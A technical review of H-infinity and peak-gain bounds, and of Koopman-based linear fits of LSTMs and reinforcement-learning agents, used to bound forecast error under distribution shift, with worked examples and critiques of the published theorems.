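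Later methods need fewer tests. *A Regularity Result for the Singular Values of a Transfer Matrix* (Boyd and Balakrishnan, 1990) gives an algorithm that converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step once the estimate is close. Eigenvalue calculations take most of the computing time, and *Faster and more accurate computation of the H∞ norm via optimization* (Benner and Mitchell, 2017) reduces their number by relying more on standard optimization tools. Its code is often several times faster than earlier code. A good routine also reports the frequency of the peak, which shows whether the worst disturbance is a constant bias, a daily cycle or something faster.

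### The bounded real lemma

A different route proves the bound directly in time, without frequencies. For the leaky memory with A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, the following holds whatever the values of d_t and δ_{t-1}:

d_t² − δ_{t-1}² − (10 δ_t² − 10 δ_{t-1}²) = 0.9 (d_t − δ_{t-1})²

(To check it, replace δ_t with 0.9 δ_{t-1} + 0.1 d_t and multiply out.) The right-hand side is a square and can't be negative, so

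10 δ_t² − 10 δ_{t-1}² ≤ d_t² − δ_{t-1}²

When we sum this inequality over all steps, everything on the left cancels except ten times the square of the final deviation, which is not negative. The total energy of the deviation therefore can't exceed that of the disturbance, so γ is at most 1. The two sides of the inequality are equal when d_t = δ_{t-1}, which happens once the deviation has settled under a constant offset.

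The quantity 10δ² works like a store of energy. At each step the store grows by no more than the energy that comes in through d minus the energy counted in δ. For a model with many state values, a symmetric matrix P replaces the number 10, and the condition becomes

(Aδ + Bd)ᵀ P (Aδ + Bd) − δᵀPδ < γ²‖d‖² − ‖δ‖²

for every δ and d that are not both zero. The bounded real lemma states that a positive definite P with this property (one for which δᵀPδ is positive for every nonzero δ) exists exactly when A is stable and the H-infinity norm is below γ. In the scalar example, 10 is the borderline value at γ = 1, and any larger γ leaves room for the strict inequality.

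The lemma does not give a false bound when A = 1.1. With d = 0, the condition requires 1.21p − p < −1, which no positive p satisfies, so a solver reports failure for every γ instead of returning 1.

When A and B are known, the condition is a linear matrix inequality in P and γ², and standard convex optimization solvers can find the smallest γ that satisfies it. They also return P, so anyone can check the inequality without trusting the solver. But the problem is large. With 512 state values, P has 131,328 separate entries, and for a fixed model bisection usually takes less computation. The inequality is more useful when part of the system is still to be chosen, for instance when an engineer designs feedback to lower the norm. Dahdah and Forbes used it when A and B were unknown. The condition then contains products of unknowns and is no longer convex, so they solved it by holding some of the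 unknowns fixed while adjusting the others, then swapping. They report that problems with several hundred state functions could take days.

### When the limit is on the peak

The H-infinity norm compares the energy of a system's output with the energy of its input. A sensor's data sheet, however, is more likely to limit the error at each reading, and an operator may care more about the largest deviation than about the total. According to *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers* (Pearson and Boyd, 1987), the H-infinity norm determines a system's RMS gain, and the ℓ1 norm determines its peak gain.

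Both kinds of peak gain can be calculated from the impulse response, which is the sequence of deviations after a single disturbance of 1. For the leaky memory, this sequence is 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The deviation at any step is the sum of past disturbances weighted by these numbers.

If the energy norm of the disturbance is at most 1, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the deviation at any step is at most the square root of the sum of the squared weights, 0.1/√0.19 = 0.229. This bound is the energy-to-peak gain. The disturbance that reaches it starts small and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step, so most of its energy arrives just before the deviation peaks.

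Suppose instead that the disturbance stays between −1 and +1 at every step. In the worst case, each past disturbance has size 1 and the same sign as its weight, so the deviation approaches the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008), a set of Stanford lecture notes, proves that this sum equals the peak-to-peak gain. A constant disturbance is the worst here because all the weights are positive. If the weights change sign, the worst disturbance switches between +1 and −1, as it does about every six steps in the resonant example.

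| Gain | How to compute it, for one input and one output | Leaky memory | Resonant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to energy (H-infinity norm) | peak of the frequency response | 1 | 21.4 |
| Energy to peak | square root of the sum of squared weights | 0.229 | 4.8 |
| Peak to peak (ℓ1 norm) | sum of absolute weights | 1 | about 27 |

The H-infinity norm can be used in place of the other two, but the limit it gives can be looser. No single step of the deviation can exceed the energy norm of the whole sequence, so γα is also a valid limit on the peak, and Termehchi and colleagues use it as one. For the leaky memory, this limit is 1 per unit of disturbance energy, while the true figure is 0.229. A tighter limit would use the energy-to-peak gain, which for a model with many state values is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the controllability Gramian, the sum of A^k B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)^k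 over all k. Termehchi and colleagues already compute this matrix to find which states the input can influence, so the tighter limit would take little extra work.

The H-infinity bound on the peak deviation is looser when the disturbance is also limited by its peak, as in their experiments. For the leaky memory, a disturbance of at most 1 per step over 96 steps can have an energy norm as large as √96 ≈ 9.8. Since γ = 1, the energy norm of the deviation is also at most 9.8, and its peak can't exceed that. The H-infinity bound therefore allows a deviation of 9.8 at a single step, while the true limit is 1, the peak-to-peak gain. Using the energy-to-peak gain instead of γ would give a limit of 2.2.

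Over a year of hourly readings, the same method gives a bound of 94 on the deviation, while the true limit is still 1. In the resonant example, it gives a bound of 210 over 96 steps, while the true limit is about 27.

The H-infinity norm gives a close limit on the total deviation in this case. A constant offset of 1 over 96 steps produces a deviation with an energy norm of 9.1, and the limit is 9.8. The limit is loose when applied to a single step, because it then assumes that a deviation spread over four days could all occur within one hour.

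Stephen Boyd and John Doyle proved in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987) that the peak-to-peak gain is at most 2n + 1 times the H-infinity norm, where n is the number of state values. Unlike √T, this factor doesn't grow with time, so it gives a tighter bound over long enough periods. Over 96 steps, √T is 9.8. The factor 2n + 1 is 3 for the leaky memory, but it is 1,025 for a model with 512 state values, so √T gives a much tighter bound for that model.

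Computing the peak-to-peak gain directly is better still, but it has a drawback. Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992), in *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*, point out that the number of terms to add up depends on how slowly the system's memory decays, whereas the work for the H-infinity norm depends only on the number of states and the accuracy required. The leaky memory needs 44 terms to come within 1% of the full sum, and would need 459 with A = 0.99. Balakrishnan and Boyd also derive upper and lower bounds on the sum of the omitted terms, so a program can stop once the result is accurate enough.

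This drawback disappears for a forecaster with a fixed input window. A window of 96 steps has 96 terms, B, AB, A²B and so on, each obtained by multiplying the previous one by A. Adding up the absolute values in each row across these terms gives the exact worst-case deviation of each state value in the linear model, under a peak limit on a single input. The sum also shows when a model is unstable. For A = 1.1 and B = 0.1, the sum is about 9,400, while the frequency formula gives 1.

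## How does the norm yield a bound for a trained LSTM?

Termehchi and colleagues apply their method to an LSTM that takes 96 hourly readings of a building's electricity use and forecasts the next 24. The network has two layers, each with 128 cell-state values and 128 hidden-state values, so its state has 512 values in total. A final linear step, the readout, turns the second layer's hidden state into forecasts.

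No fixed matrices A and B reproduce an LSTM exactly, because its gates change with the input. Termehchi and colleagues justify their linear fit with a theory that goes back to Bernard Koopman in 1931.

### The Koopman idea

A nonlinear system can follow linear rules if we track functions of its state as well as the state itself. Take a system with two state values:

p_t = 0.9 p_{t-1}
q_t = 0.5 q_{t-1} + p_{t-1}²

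The square makes the second rule nonlinear, so we add a third quantity, r = p². Its rule is r_t = 0.81 r_{t-1}, and the rule for q becomes q_t = 0.5 q_{t-1} + r_{t-1}. All three rules are linear and exact.

In Koopman theory, functions of the state, such as p, q and p², are called observables. The Koopman operator takes each observable to its value one step later. This operator is always linear, because the next value of a sum of observables is the sum of their next values. But it usually acts on infinitely many observables. Three are enough in the example because p² depends only on its own past. If the rule were q_t = 0.5 q_{t-1}², we would need q² to predict q, then q⁴ to predict q², then q⁸, and so on.

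Inputs make this harder. With p_t = 0.9 p_{t-1} + x_t, the square of p_t is 0.81 p_{t-1}² + 1.8 p_{t-1} x_t + x_t², and no fixed A and B can produce the product of p and x. To keep the theory exact, Termehchi and colleagues follow Milan Korda and Igor Mezić, who treat the whole future input sequence as part of the state. For the fit, they keep only the current input and let it enter linearly. Dahdah and Forbes point out that an untransformed input is not enough when the input's effect depends on the state, even if the system is linear in the input. Adding products of state and input as observables would cover those systems, and an LSTM's gates create such products at every step.

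The result then depends on the choice of observables. Termehchi and colleagues choose the raw state values and call this set "sufficiently rich" because it includes every coordinate of the state. This lets us recover the state from the observables, but it doesn't guarantee that the observables follow linear rules. In the example, p and q include every coordinate, but the rule for q still depends on p².

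With raw states as observables, the method is ordinary linear regression of the next state on the current state and the input, and the Koopman theory does not make it more accurate. Other work makes more use of the theory. Dahdah and Forbes add powers and products of their measurements. *Scaling Law of Neural Koopman Operators* (2026), which deals with robots, trains a neural network to find the observables together with A and B.

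### Fitting A and B

The regression method is dynamic mode decomposition with control, or DMDc, which Proctor, Brunton and Kutz developed for systems with external inputs. It has three steps:

1. Run the trained network on many input sequences and record the old state s_{t-1}, the input x_t and the new state s_t at each step.
2. Collect the old states as the columns of a matrix S, the inputs as the columns of X, and the new states as the columns of Ξ.
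3. Find the A and B that minimize the sum of ‖s_t − A s_{t-1} − B x_t‖² over all recorded steps.

The solution is [A B] = Ξ [S; X]⁺, where [S; X] is S stacked on X and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. The records may come from many separate sequences, because each record is complete on its own.

Here is a fit small enough to do by hand, for a network with one state value:

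| Old state | Input | New state | New state according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.733 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.167 |

The first two rows alone would give A = 0.8 and B = 0.5. These values predict 1.3 for the third row, but the network saturates and reaches only 1.1. Least squares spreads the discrepancy over all three rows and gives A = 0.733 and B = 0.433. The H-infinity norm, which is B/(1 − A) here, falls from 2.5 to 1.6. So the norm depends on which states and inputs are in the recordings.

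For the electricity forecaster, Termehchi and colleagues record states on the test data, the last 876 hours of a one-year series. Each state value in the first layer needs 257 coefficients (256 for the layer's old state and one for the input), and each in the second layer needs 384. Many state values of a trained network move together, so the recordings may barely determine some of these coefficients. To handle this, DMDc can fit the model to only the strongest patterns of joint variation in the data. Termehchi and colleagues suggest choosing the number of patterns by how much of the variation they capture, or by cross-validation. Keeping every pattern gives the plain least-squares fit.

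Dropping patterns may have little effect on the norm. When Dahdah and Forbes kept 14 of 34 patterns for the soft robot arm described earlier, the frequency response stayed nearly the same, although the average prediction error rose. Methods of this kind can also produce eigenvalues that the real system doesn't have. *ReLaX* (2025), a paper on large reasoning models, warns that this often happens with complex systems. A false eigenvalue just inside the unit circle can make the norm many times too high.

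The model s_t ≈ A s_{t-1} + B x_t also has no constant term, which can distort the norm badly. Suppose a state value has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the inputs are independent with mean zero, and the effect of each input halves at every step. The true gain is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. A regression without a constant term gives A = 0.995 and a norm of about 200, because repeating the last value predicts a number that is always close to 5 well. Subtracting the average from each state value before the fit solves the problem. Dahdah and Forbes do this, but the procedure in Termehchi and colleagues' appendix fits the recorded states directly.

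### Stacking the layers

Termehchi and colleagues fit each layer separately. The first layer's input is the electricity reading, and the second layer's input is the first layer's hidden state. If u_t is the state of the first layer, v_t is the state of the second, and C₁ is a matrix that picks the hidden state out of u, the combined model is

u_t = A₁ u_{t-1} + B₁ x_t
v_t = A₂ v_{t-1} + B₂ C₁ u_{t-1}

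Written as a single system with state (u, v), it has the matrices

A = [A₁, 0; B₂C₁, A₂],  B = [B₁; 0]

where semicolons separate the rows. With more layers, the pattern continues down the diagonal.

In the real network, the second layer receives the first layer's hidden state from the same step, u_t, but the block matrix delays this signal by one step. The delay does not change the norm, because it shifts a sine wave in time without changing its height.

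The eigenvalues of A are those of A₁ and A₂ together, so the stacked model is stable exactly when both layers are. Its norm can be well below the product of the layers' norms. For example, if the first layer triples a constant offset and leaves a daily cycle unchanged, and the second layer does the reverse, the stack triples both signals, while the product of the norms is at least nine. The block matrix captures how each layer treats each signal, but it also carries the first layer's errors into the second, because the second layer is fitted using the first layer's real hidden states and in the stacked model receives only the linear model's approximation of them.

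### From the norm to the hidden state

The forecast depends only on the top layer's hidden state, so Termehchi and colleagues bound the deviation of its 128 values. Let h_t be this hidden state in the original run and ĥ_t the hidden state in the shifted run. From here on, γ is the H-infinity norm of the linear model from the disturbance d to the difference ĥ − h.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the model is stable, that both runs start from the same state, and that the energy norm of the disturbance is at most α. Then

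Σ ‖ĥ_t − h_t‖² ≤ γ²α²
max ‖ĥ_t − h_t‖ ≤ γα

The first line is the energy gain derived earlier, with both sides squared, and the second is the resulting limit on a single step.

Suppose that γ = 2 and that each of the 96 readings may be wrong by up to 0.1 kilowatts. Then α = 0.1 × √96 = 0.98, and the energy norm of the hidden-state deviation over the whole window is at most 1.96. (The value of γ is invented for illustration.)

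The theorem's limit on a single step is uninformative for large disturbances. Each hidden value of an LSTM lies between −1 and 1, so a vector of 128 hidden values can never change by more than 2√128 ≈ 22.6 in Euclidean length. With γ = 2, the theorem improves on this trivial limit only when α is below about 11.

### From the hidden state to the forecast

The readout may use several recent hidden states, from step t − τ to step t. Termehchi and colleagues assume that it is Lipschitz continuous with constant G, which means that the forecast never changes by more than G times the change in the hidden states. There are τ + 1 hidden states in the window, and each changes by at most γα, so the change in the whole window is at most √(τ+1) γα. This gives

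change in the forecast ≤ G √(τ+1) γα

The electricity forecaster uses the last 24 hidden states, one for each forecast hour, so τ = 23 and the window factor is √24 = 4.9.

The window factor isn't necessary, because the first line of Theorem 1 limits the sum of squared deviations over all steps, including the 24 in the window. The energy norm of the change in the window is at most γα, so the forecast changes by at most Gγα. Termehchi and colleagues mention that knowing the readout's structure may remove the factor, but this argument works for any readout with Lipschitz constant G in the energy norm. If G = 0.5 in the example above, the limit on the change in the 24-hour forecast drops from 4.8 to 0.98.

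This forecaster's readout multiplies every hidden state by the same list of weights, w, so we can include w in the matrix C and compute the norm from the disturbance to the forecast itself, instead of bounding the hidden state first and then multiplying by the length of w. The result is never larger than Gγ, and it is much smaller if the deviations mostly occur in directions that the readout ignores.

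### From the forecast to the loss

What finally matters is how much worse the forecasts become, and this also depends on whether the right answers move. Let y be the right answer and q the forecast before the shift, with ŷ and q̂ after it. Termehchi and colleagues assume that the right answers change by at most β and that the loss has a Lipschitz constant L:

|loss(ŷ, q̂) − loss(y, q)| ≤ L (‖ŷ − y‖ + ‖q̂ − q‖)

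The absolute error satisfies this with L = 1. Inserting the two limits and averaging over all sequences gives

|average loss after the shift − average loss before it| ≤ L (β + G √(τ+1) γα)

This is the bound that the proof of their Corollary 1 establishes. The corollary itself, as printed, puts the closing bracket in a different place:

L (β + G √(τ+1)) γα

The printed bound and the bound from the proof agree when β = 0. The printed bound multiplies β by γα, so it can be too small when β is not zero. For example, with L = 1, G = 1, τ = 0, γα = 0.2 and β = 0.1, if a forecast starts exactly right, then the correct value rises by 0.1 and the forecast falls by 0.2, the error is 0.3. The bound from the proof is 0.3, but the printed bound is 0.22.

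The corollary also covers only part of what Termehchi and colleagues call the generalization error, which is the gap between the average loss on the training samples and the expected loss after the shift. The bound starts from the expected loss on the original distribution, so it leaves out the difference between that loss and the training loss. A complete bound would have to add this difference, which can be large if the network has memorized its training data.

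### Where β comes from

Termehchi and colleagues present the corollary as a bound for both covariate shift and concept drift. But β is an assumption, and they say its relation to α depends on the application and has to come from knowledge of how the data arise.

| Situation | Limit β on the change in the right answers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A rain gauge reads too high, and the river is unchanged | 0 | The river doesn't depend on the gauge |
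| More rain falls, and the river responds to rain as before | The river's sensitivity to rain, times α | Knowledge of the river |
| A network forecasts a series from its own past, and the whole series shifts | α, if α also covers the forecast hours | The right answers are later values of the same series |
| Someone builds a dam upstream, and the rain is unchanged | Any value, although α = 0 | Assumption |

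The second row shows that β can be nonzero under covariate shift. P(y | x) stays the same, but a different x usually comes with a different y.

The electricity experiments belong in the third row. Termehchi and colleagues add the disturbance to the whole series, so it changes both the 96 input hours and the 24 hours to be forecast. They set β = α, which is safe but larger than necessary. They use α = √96 a, the largest energy norm the disturbance can have over the input hours if no reading changes by more than a. Its norm over the forecast hours is at most √24 a, so β = α/2 would be enough.

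For the dam, α is zero, so the bound reduces to Lβ. This is just the limit on the change in loss that was already assumed, and it doesn't depend on the network's norm. An operator can learn something about concept drift from the bound only if someone, such as a hydrologist, can say how much the dam will change the flow.

### The version for squared error

Squared error has no Lipschitz constant, because it rises faster the larger the error already is. The electricity forecaster trains on squared error, so Termehchi and colleagues derive a separate bound. Write e = y − q for the original error, and let m be the limit on the combined movement of right answer and forecast:

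m = β + G √(τ+1) γα

The shifted error is e plus a change c whose length is at most m. Expanding the square gives

‖e + c‖² − ‖e‖² = 2 e·c + ‖c‖² ≤ 2 m ‖e‖ + m²

where e·c is the sum of the products of matching entries. After averaging, the expected squared error changes by at most 2m times the average length of the original error, plus m². If the original error always has length 1, an m of 0.1 allows a rise of 0.21 and an m of 1 allows a rise of 3. A network that already forecasts badly thus has a looser bound for the same disturbance.

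The bound is easier to use in terms of the root mean square error. The length of the shifted error is at most ‖e‖ + m, so the root mean square length rises by at most m, whatever the original error was. Over 24 forecast hours, the root mean square error per hour rises by at most m/√24. In the running example, γ = 2, G = 0.5 and the readings are wrong by up to 0.1 kilowatts. If the true electricity use doesn't change, so that β = 0, the root mean square forecast error rises by at most 0.98 kilowatts with the window factor and 0.2 kilowatts without it.

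### The 2025 version for reinforcement learning

The same group first used the method on agents that learn by trial and error. *Koopman-Based Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Wireless Communications* (Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang, 2025) simulates a drone that provides a radio link to 20 moving users in an area 100 metres square. The agent chooses where the drone flies next, and its reward rises with the number of users served and how fairly the drone serves them.

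The state in this study consists of the positions of the drone and the users, not of numbers inside a network. Errors can still build up, because each action affects the next state and each state affects the next action. The disturbance w also enters at a different place. It is added directly to the next state, as if something pushed the drone or the users off course:

x_{k+1} = h(x_k) + w_k

In the linear model, this means B is the identity matrix. Because the system is random, the model describes the average state x̄ over many independent runs, with x̄_{k+1} ≈ K x̄_k + w̄_k. A second fitted matrix maps the average state to the average action. The norm of (zI − K)^{-1} bounds the deviation of the average state, and that bound times the largest singular value of the second matrix bounds the deviation of the average action.

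Because the analysis works with averages, the bound on the change in total reward includes the typical scatter of states and actions around their averages, both before and after the change in the environment. The bound therefore stays above zero even without a disturbance. The scatter after the change also cannot be measured in advance.

The condition on the disturbance is also stricter than in the LSTM paper, because it limits the peak of the disturbance's frequency spectrum instead of its energy norm. A constant offset of 1 over 96 steps has a spectral peak of 96 and an energy norm of 9.8, so the newer theorem gives a limit about ten times lower for the same offset and the same norm.

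Termehchi and colleagues compared two standard training algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They fitted K to 60,000 steps for each and reported norms of 2,914 for SAC and 14,545 for PPO. They then changed the users' speed, the radio noise and how much of the signal the air absorbed. The measured deviations stayed well below the bounds, and the changes affected PPO's reward more than SAC's, as expected from PPO's larger norm.

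The norms don't support this conclusion. The paper lists the five largest eigenvalues of K for each algorithm, and all ten have a magnitude slightly above 1. The fitted models are therefore unstable, and the formula for the norm returns a number that is not a gain. The figure for SAC also isn't the peak of the formula. One of SAC's eigenvalues, 1.0000035 + 0.0016401i, lies less than 0.000005 from the unit circle, so the formula must exceed 200,000 at the nearest frequency. A search over a grid of frequencies could easily miss such a narrow peak. With the correct peak, SAC might well have the higher number.

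The tests also use the same number for the limit on w and for each factor's change relative to its normal value. But a 10% change in walking speed or radio noise is not a disturbance of 0.1 in the positions, so the comparison with the bound is hard to interpret.

### Fitting with a stability limit or a gain penalty

An unstable fit cannot be used for the bound, so one option is to rule it out during the regression. Dahdah and Forbes (2021), in *Linear Matrix Inequality Approaches to Koopman Operator Approximation*, rewrote the least-squares problem so that conditions such as stability can be added, but they reported no numerical results. Their later work on the aircraft test beam and the robot arm, already described, tested two such conditions.

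One is a limit on the eigenvalues. The fit must come with a positive definite matrix P such that

AᵀPA − ρ²P

is negative definite, which forces every eigenvalue of A to have a length below ρ. The other is a penalty on the gain. Instead of minimizing the squared prediction error alone, the program minimizes

squared prediction error + penalty weight × H-infinity norm

A finite norm in this problem implies a stable model, so the penalty also takes care of stability.

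For the robot arm, the eigenvalue limit made A smaller but B larger, and the gain stayed about as high as in the unrestricted fit. The penalty made both matrices smaller and the prediction errors more consistent across the four test recordings. Dahdah and Forbes also tried a variant that penalized the gain only at high frequencies, where measurement noise tends to dominate, and allowed a high gain at low frequencies.

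These are good reasons to use a penalty when designing a controller from a noisy recording. But a bound on a trained network has to hold for the network itself, so the penalty is risky here, because it lowers the norm of the fitted model without changing the network. Dahdah and Forbes note that the frequency response of their fitted model is not that of the nonlinear system, but they care only about the fitted model's response because they design controllers for that model.

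Suppose a network is linear, with s_t = 0.9 s_{t-1} + x_t, so its gain is 10. If a penalized fit returns A = 0.85 and B = 1, the computed norm is 6.7. When the inputs are random and independent across steps, the one-step prediction error is only 5% of the typical size of the state, which most people would accept as a good fit. But a constant offset over 96 steps produces a state deviation with 9.3 times the energy norm of the offset. So 6.7 is not a valid upper bound, and a heavier penalty would make it look even better by lowering it further.

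Limiting the eigenvalues of the fitted model can also make the computed norm too low when the network has a long memory. For example, if the network keeps 99.9% of a value at each step but the fit allows at most 99%, the computed norm can be ten times too low.

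## Does a bound on the linear model hold for the network itself?

A bound on the linear model does not necessarily hold for the network itself. Theorem 1 of Termehchi and colleagues is worded as a claim about a trained LSTM, but its proof treats the hidden-state deviation as the output of the fitted linear model. The real network follows that model only approximately, and the theorem does not account for the difference. Dahdah and Forbes, by contrast, include a residual term in their equations for the part of each new state that A and B fail to predict.

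Termehchi and colleagues don't report the size of this residual for their electricity forecaster, either over one step or over a whole window, so readers can't tell whether the DMDc fit is off by 1% or 50%.

### A saturated network

Take a network with one state value:

h_t = tanh(0.9 h_{t-1} + 0.5 x_t)

Suppose its inputs in training were always close to 2. The state then stays near 0.952, where tanh is almost flat, with a slope of 0.093. Multiplying both coefficients by this slope gives the local linear model for deviations:

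δ_t = 0.0836 δ_{t-1} + 0.0465 d_t

A bound on the linear model can fail for the network itself. For example, the one-unit network x_{t+1} = tanh(0.9x_t + 0.5u_t) settles at a state of about 0.95 when its input is held at 2. Linearizing there gives δx_{t+1} = 0.0836 δx_t + 0.0465 δu_t, which has an H-infinity norm of 0.0465/(1 − 0.0836) = 0.051. If the input then drops to zero and stays there, the network's state decays to zero, so its deviation approaches 0.95. For an input shift of 2, the linear model allows a deviation of only 0.051 × 2 = 0.10.

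| Constant shift in the input | True deviation, eventually | Limit from the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0054 | 0.0051 |
| −0.3 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| −1 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The effect of even the smallest downward shift in the table slightly exceeds the bound, because tanh gets steeper as the input falls. Upward shifts push the state further into the flat part of tanh, and the bound holds for them.

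A linear model can fit the recordings well and still be wrong about a large input shift. If the training inputs scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the linear model explains more than 99% of the variation in the next state. Its prediction for the shift to zero is still off by a factor of nine, because the recordings contain no inputs near zero.

These numbers assume a fit that subtracts the averages first. Without that step, the linear model has no constant term, so matching a state of 0.952 at an input of 2 requires a gain for constant offsets of about 0.952/2 = 0.48. This gain is correct for the drop to zero, because the real network also settles at zero when its input is zero. But a shift of −2.5 moves the network's state by 1.66, which exceeds the model's limit of 1.19.

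### The same failure in an LSTM

In an LSTM, a shift can also change how long the memory lasts. Here is a single cell-state value whose forget gate depends on the input:

c_t = σ(4.6 x_t) c_{t-1} + 0.1

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With inputs near zero, the gate is 0.5 and c settles at 0.2. The local linear model keeps half of any deviation at each step and has a gain of 0.46.

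A constant shift of 1 opens the gate to 0.99, so the cell loses 1% of its value per step instead of 50%. A linear model with a fixed A cannot reproduce this change. The same small additions now eventually accumulate to about 10. After 96 steps, c has risen by about 6, whereas the linear model's limit is 0.46.

### Adding the fitting error to the bound

The bound can be repaired if we know how large the residual gets. Subtracting the real network's original run from its shifted run gives

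δ_t = A δ_{t-1} + B d_t + r_t

where r_t is the residual in the shifted run minus the residual in the original run. Errors common to both runs cancel. Suppose that at every step

‖r_t‖ ≤ ε_x ‖δ_{t-1}‖ + ε_d ‖d_t‖

Let γ_s be the linear model's H-infinity norm from the disturbance to the whole state, and γ_r its norm from r to the whole state, which is the norm of (I − z^{-1}A)^{-1}. In energy norms over the whole sequence,

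‖δ‖ ≤ γ_s α + γ_r (ε_x ‖δ‖ + ε_d α)

The deviation appears on both sides, because a larger deviation causes a larger residual, which adds to the deviation. If γ_r ε_x is below 1, we can solve for it:

‖δ‖ ≤ α (γ_s + γ_r ε_d) / (1 − γ_r ε_x)

Control engineers call this a small-gain argument. The hidden state is part of the state, so the same limit covers it.

With γ_s = 2, γ_r = 10, ε_x = 0.05 and ε_d = 0.02, the corrected gain is 2.2/0.5 = 4.4, a little over twice the original. If ε_x rises to 0.09, the gain is 22, and at 0.1 the argument gives no bound.

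Long memory makes the condition harder to meet. If the slowest-decaying eigenvalue of A has magnitude ρ, γ_r is at least 1/(1 − ρ), so ε_x must be below 1 − ρ. For a model that keeps 99% of a value at each step, the residual must stay below 1% of the deviation.

Abuduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, derive a closely related condition for controllers. A controller that stabilizes the linear model also stabilizes the real system near its target if the model's error in the first derivatives is smaller than 1/γ_r, where γ_r is computed for the controlled linear model.

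Abuduweili and Liu trained standard Koopman controllers without such a check for four simulated systems that are unstable without control, such as poles balanced on carts. All 40 controllers stabilized the fitted model but were unstable near the target on the simulated system. In one case the model predicted recovery from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, but the poles fell over. When they built the system's estimated derivatives at the target into the model, all 40 controllers worked. Balancing a pole is a harsher test than forecasting electricity use, because small errors feed back through the controller. The experiments still show that a stable linear model is weak evidence that the system it approximates is stable.

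### Finding the size of the residual

For a network with known weights, ε_x can be the largest value of ‖∂f/∂s − A‖, and ε_d the largest value of ‖∂f/∂x − B‖, over a region that contains both runs and the straight lines between them. The derivatives of an LSTM are easy to compute at any one point, but finding their largest difference from A and B over a whole region is difficult with 512 state values, and sampling gives only a lower bound on that difference.

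In the tanh example, we can compute the correction by hand. If the inputs stay within 0.3 of 2, the slope of tanh stays between 0.068 and 0.127, which gives ε_x = 0.031 and ε_d = 0.017. The corrected gain is 0.072. For a shift of −0.3, the corrected bound on the deviation is 0.022 and the true deviation is 0.018, so the bound holds and is fairly tight.

If the inputs may take any value, the slope can be anything between 0 and 1, and the corrected gain is 5, about a hundred times the original. For the shift of −2, the bound on the deviation is then 10, which is useless because the state always stays between −1 and 1. The linear model also adds little once we can bound the derivatives everywhere, because we can get the same 5 without it. Since tanh never increases a difference, each step keeps at most 0.9 of the deviation and adds at most 0.5 times the disturbance, so the gain is at most 0.5/(1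 − 0.9) = 5.

### What Koopman error bounds would require

Researchers who use Koopman models for control have worked on this problem for several years. They divide the error into estimation error, which comes from having too few records, and projection error, which comes from using a finite list of observables that can't express the true dynamics.

More data reduces the estimation error. *Finite-data error bounds for Koopman-based prediction and control* (2021) gave what it describes as the first finite-data analysis for systems with control inputs. According to Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of Koopman-based control*, the number of records needed grows in proportion to

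M² / (δ ε²)

where M is the number of observables, ε the permitted error in the fitted matrix and δ the permitted chance of failure. (This δ is unrelated to the state deviation.) For 512 observables, an error of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the expression is about 260 billion, times a constant that depends on the system. The 876 hours of test data in the electricity experiment contain at most 757 windows, or about 73,000 recorded steps, and most of these overlap. This comparison is probably too harsh, because such bounds are pessimistic. Anyone with the weights can also run the network as often as they like, which is not true of a robot.

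The projection error is the main obstacle because it remains even with unlimited data. *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (2026) proves that, with a stated probability, the learning part of its error bound shrinks as data accumulate, but it has to assume a bound on the projection part.

Adding observables can't make the linear model exact for an LSTM. Suppose some list of observables includes the raw state and follows an exact linear rule, with the input entering through a fixed matrix B. For a given old state, each hidden value would then be a straight-line function of the current input. But hidden values stay between −1 and 1, and a straight-line function stays in that range for all inputs only if it is constant. The current input would then have no effect on the hidden state, so no such list exists for an LSTM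 whose hidden state depends on its current input.

Heeg and Worthmann (2026) prove a broader result in continuous time in *Limitations of LTI Koopman Modeling for Nonlinear Control Systems*. If the inputs can, roughly speaking, influence the state in every direction, an exact linear model that includes the raw state exists only when the system itself is linear, apart from a constant term. In one example, they added polynomials of increasing degree to the observables. The error in the system's own motion rose at first and then fell, but the error in the effect of the input grew.

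*Koopman operator theory*, a 2026 tutorial, has a similar example without inputs. It measures how far a set of observables is from following linear rules by the worst relative error over all combinations of them. For a system with two state values, adding the square of one value raised this error from 4.8% to 82.3%. Fitting recorded data once forward and once backward in time gives the same measure. This check would take little compute for a fitted network, but it averages over the records, so it can miss a large error at a rare state.

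Kernel methods, which build one observable around each recorded state, can bound the error at every point. The bound depends on the largest gap between data points, so the data have to fill the whole region. Termehchi and colleagues keep 50 directions of the state when they reduce their model. A grid with only two points per direction would need 2⁵⁰ data points, about 10¹⁵.

Strässer and colleagues also describe limits on the residual of the form

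‖residual‖ ≤ c_x ‖state‖ + c_u ‖input‖

with both measured from an equilibrium. This suits a controller that has to bring a system to rest. The small-gain argument above compares two runs, neither of which needs to be near an equilibrium, so it requires a limit that vanishes when the runs coincide. Applying the equilibrium version to each run separately leaves a positive limit on the deviation even when the disturbance is zero.

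A fixed limit on the residual gives a valid bound but has the same drawback. *SLiDE* (2026), which forecasts with linear dynamics and outside inputs, proves that a bounded error doesn't build up without limit if the linear dynamics are stable. In a model with A = 0.9, if the residual is at most 0.01 in each run, the residuals of two runs differ by at most 0.02 at each step, which adds at most 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the deviation between the runs. *Stability Guarantees for Data-Driven Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) combines a fixed limit with a term proportional to the trajectory's deviation from its target, so the bound is tighter when the trajectory stays close to the target.

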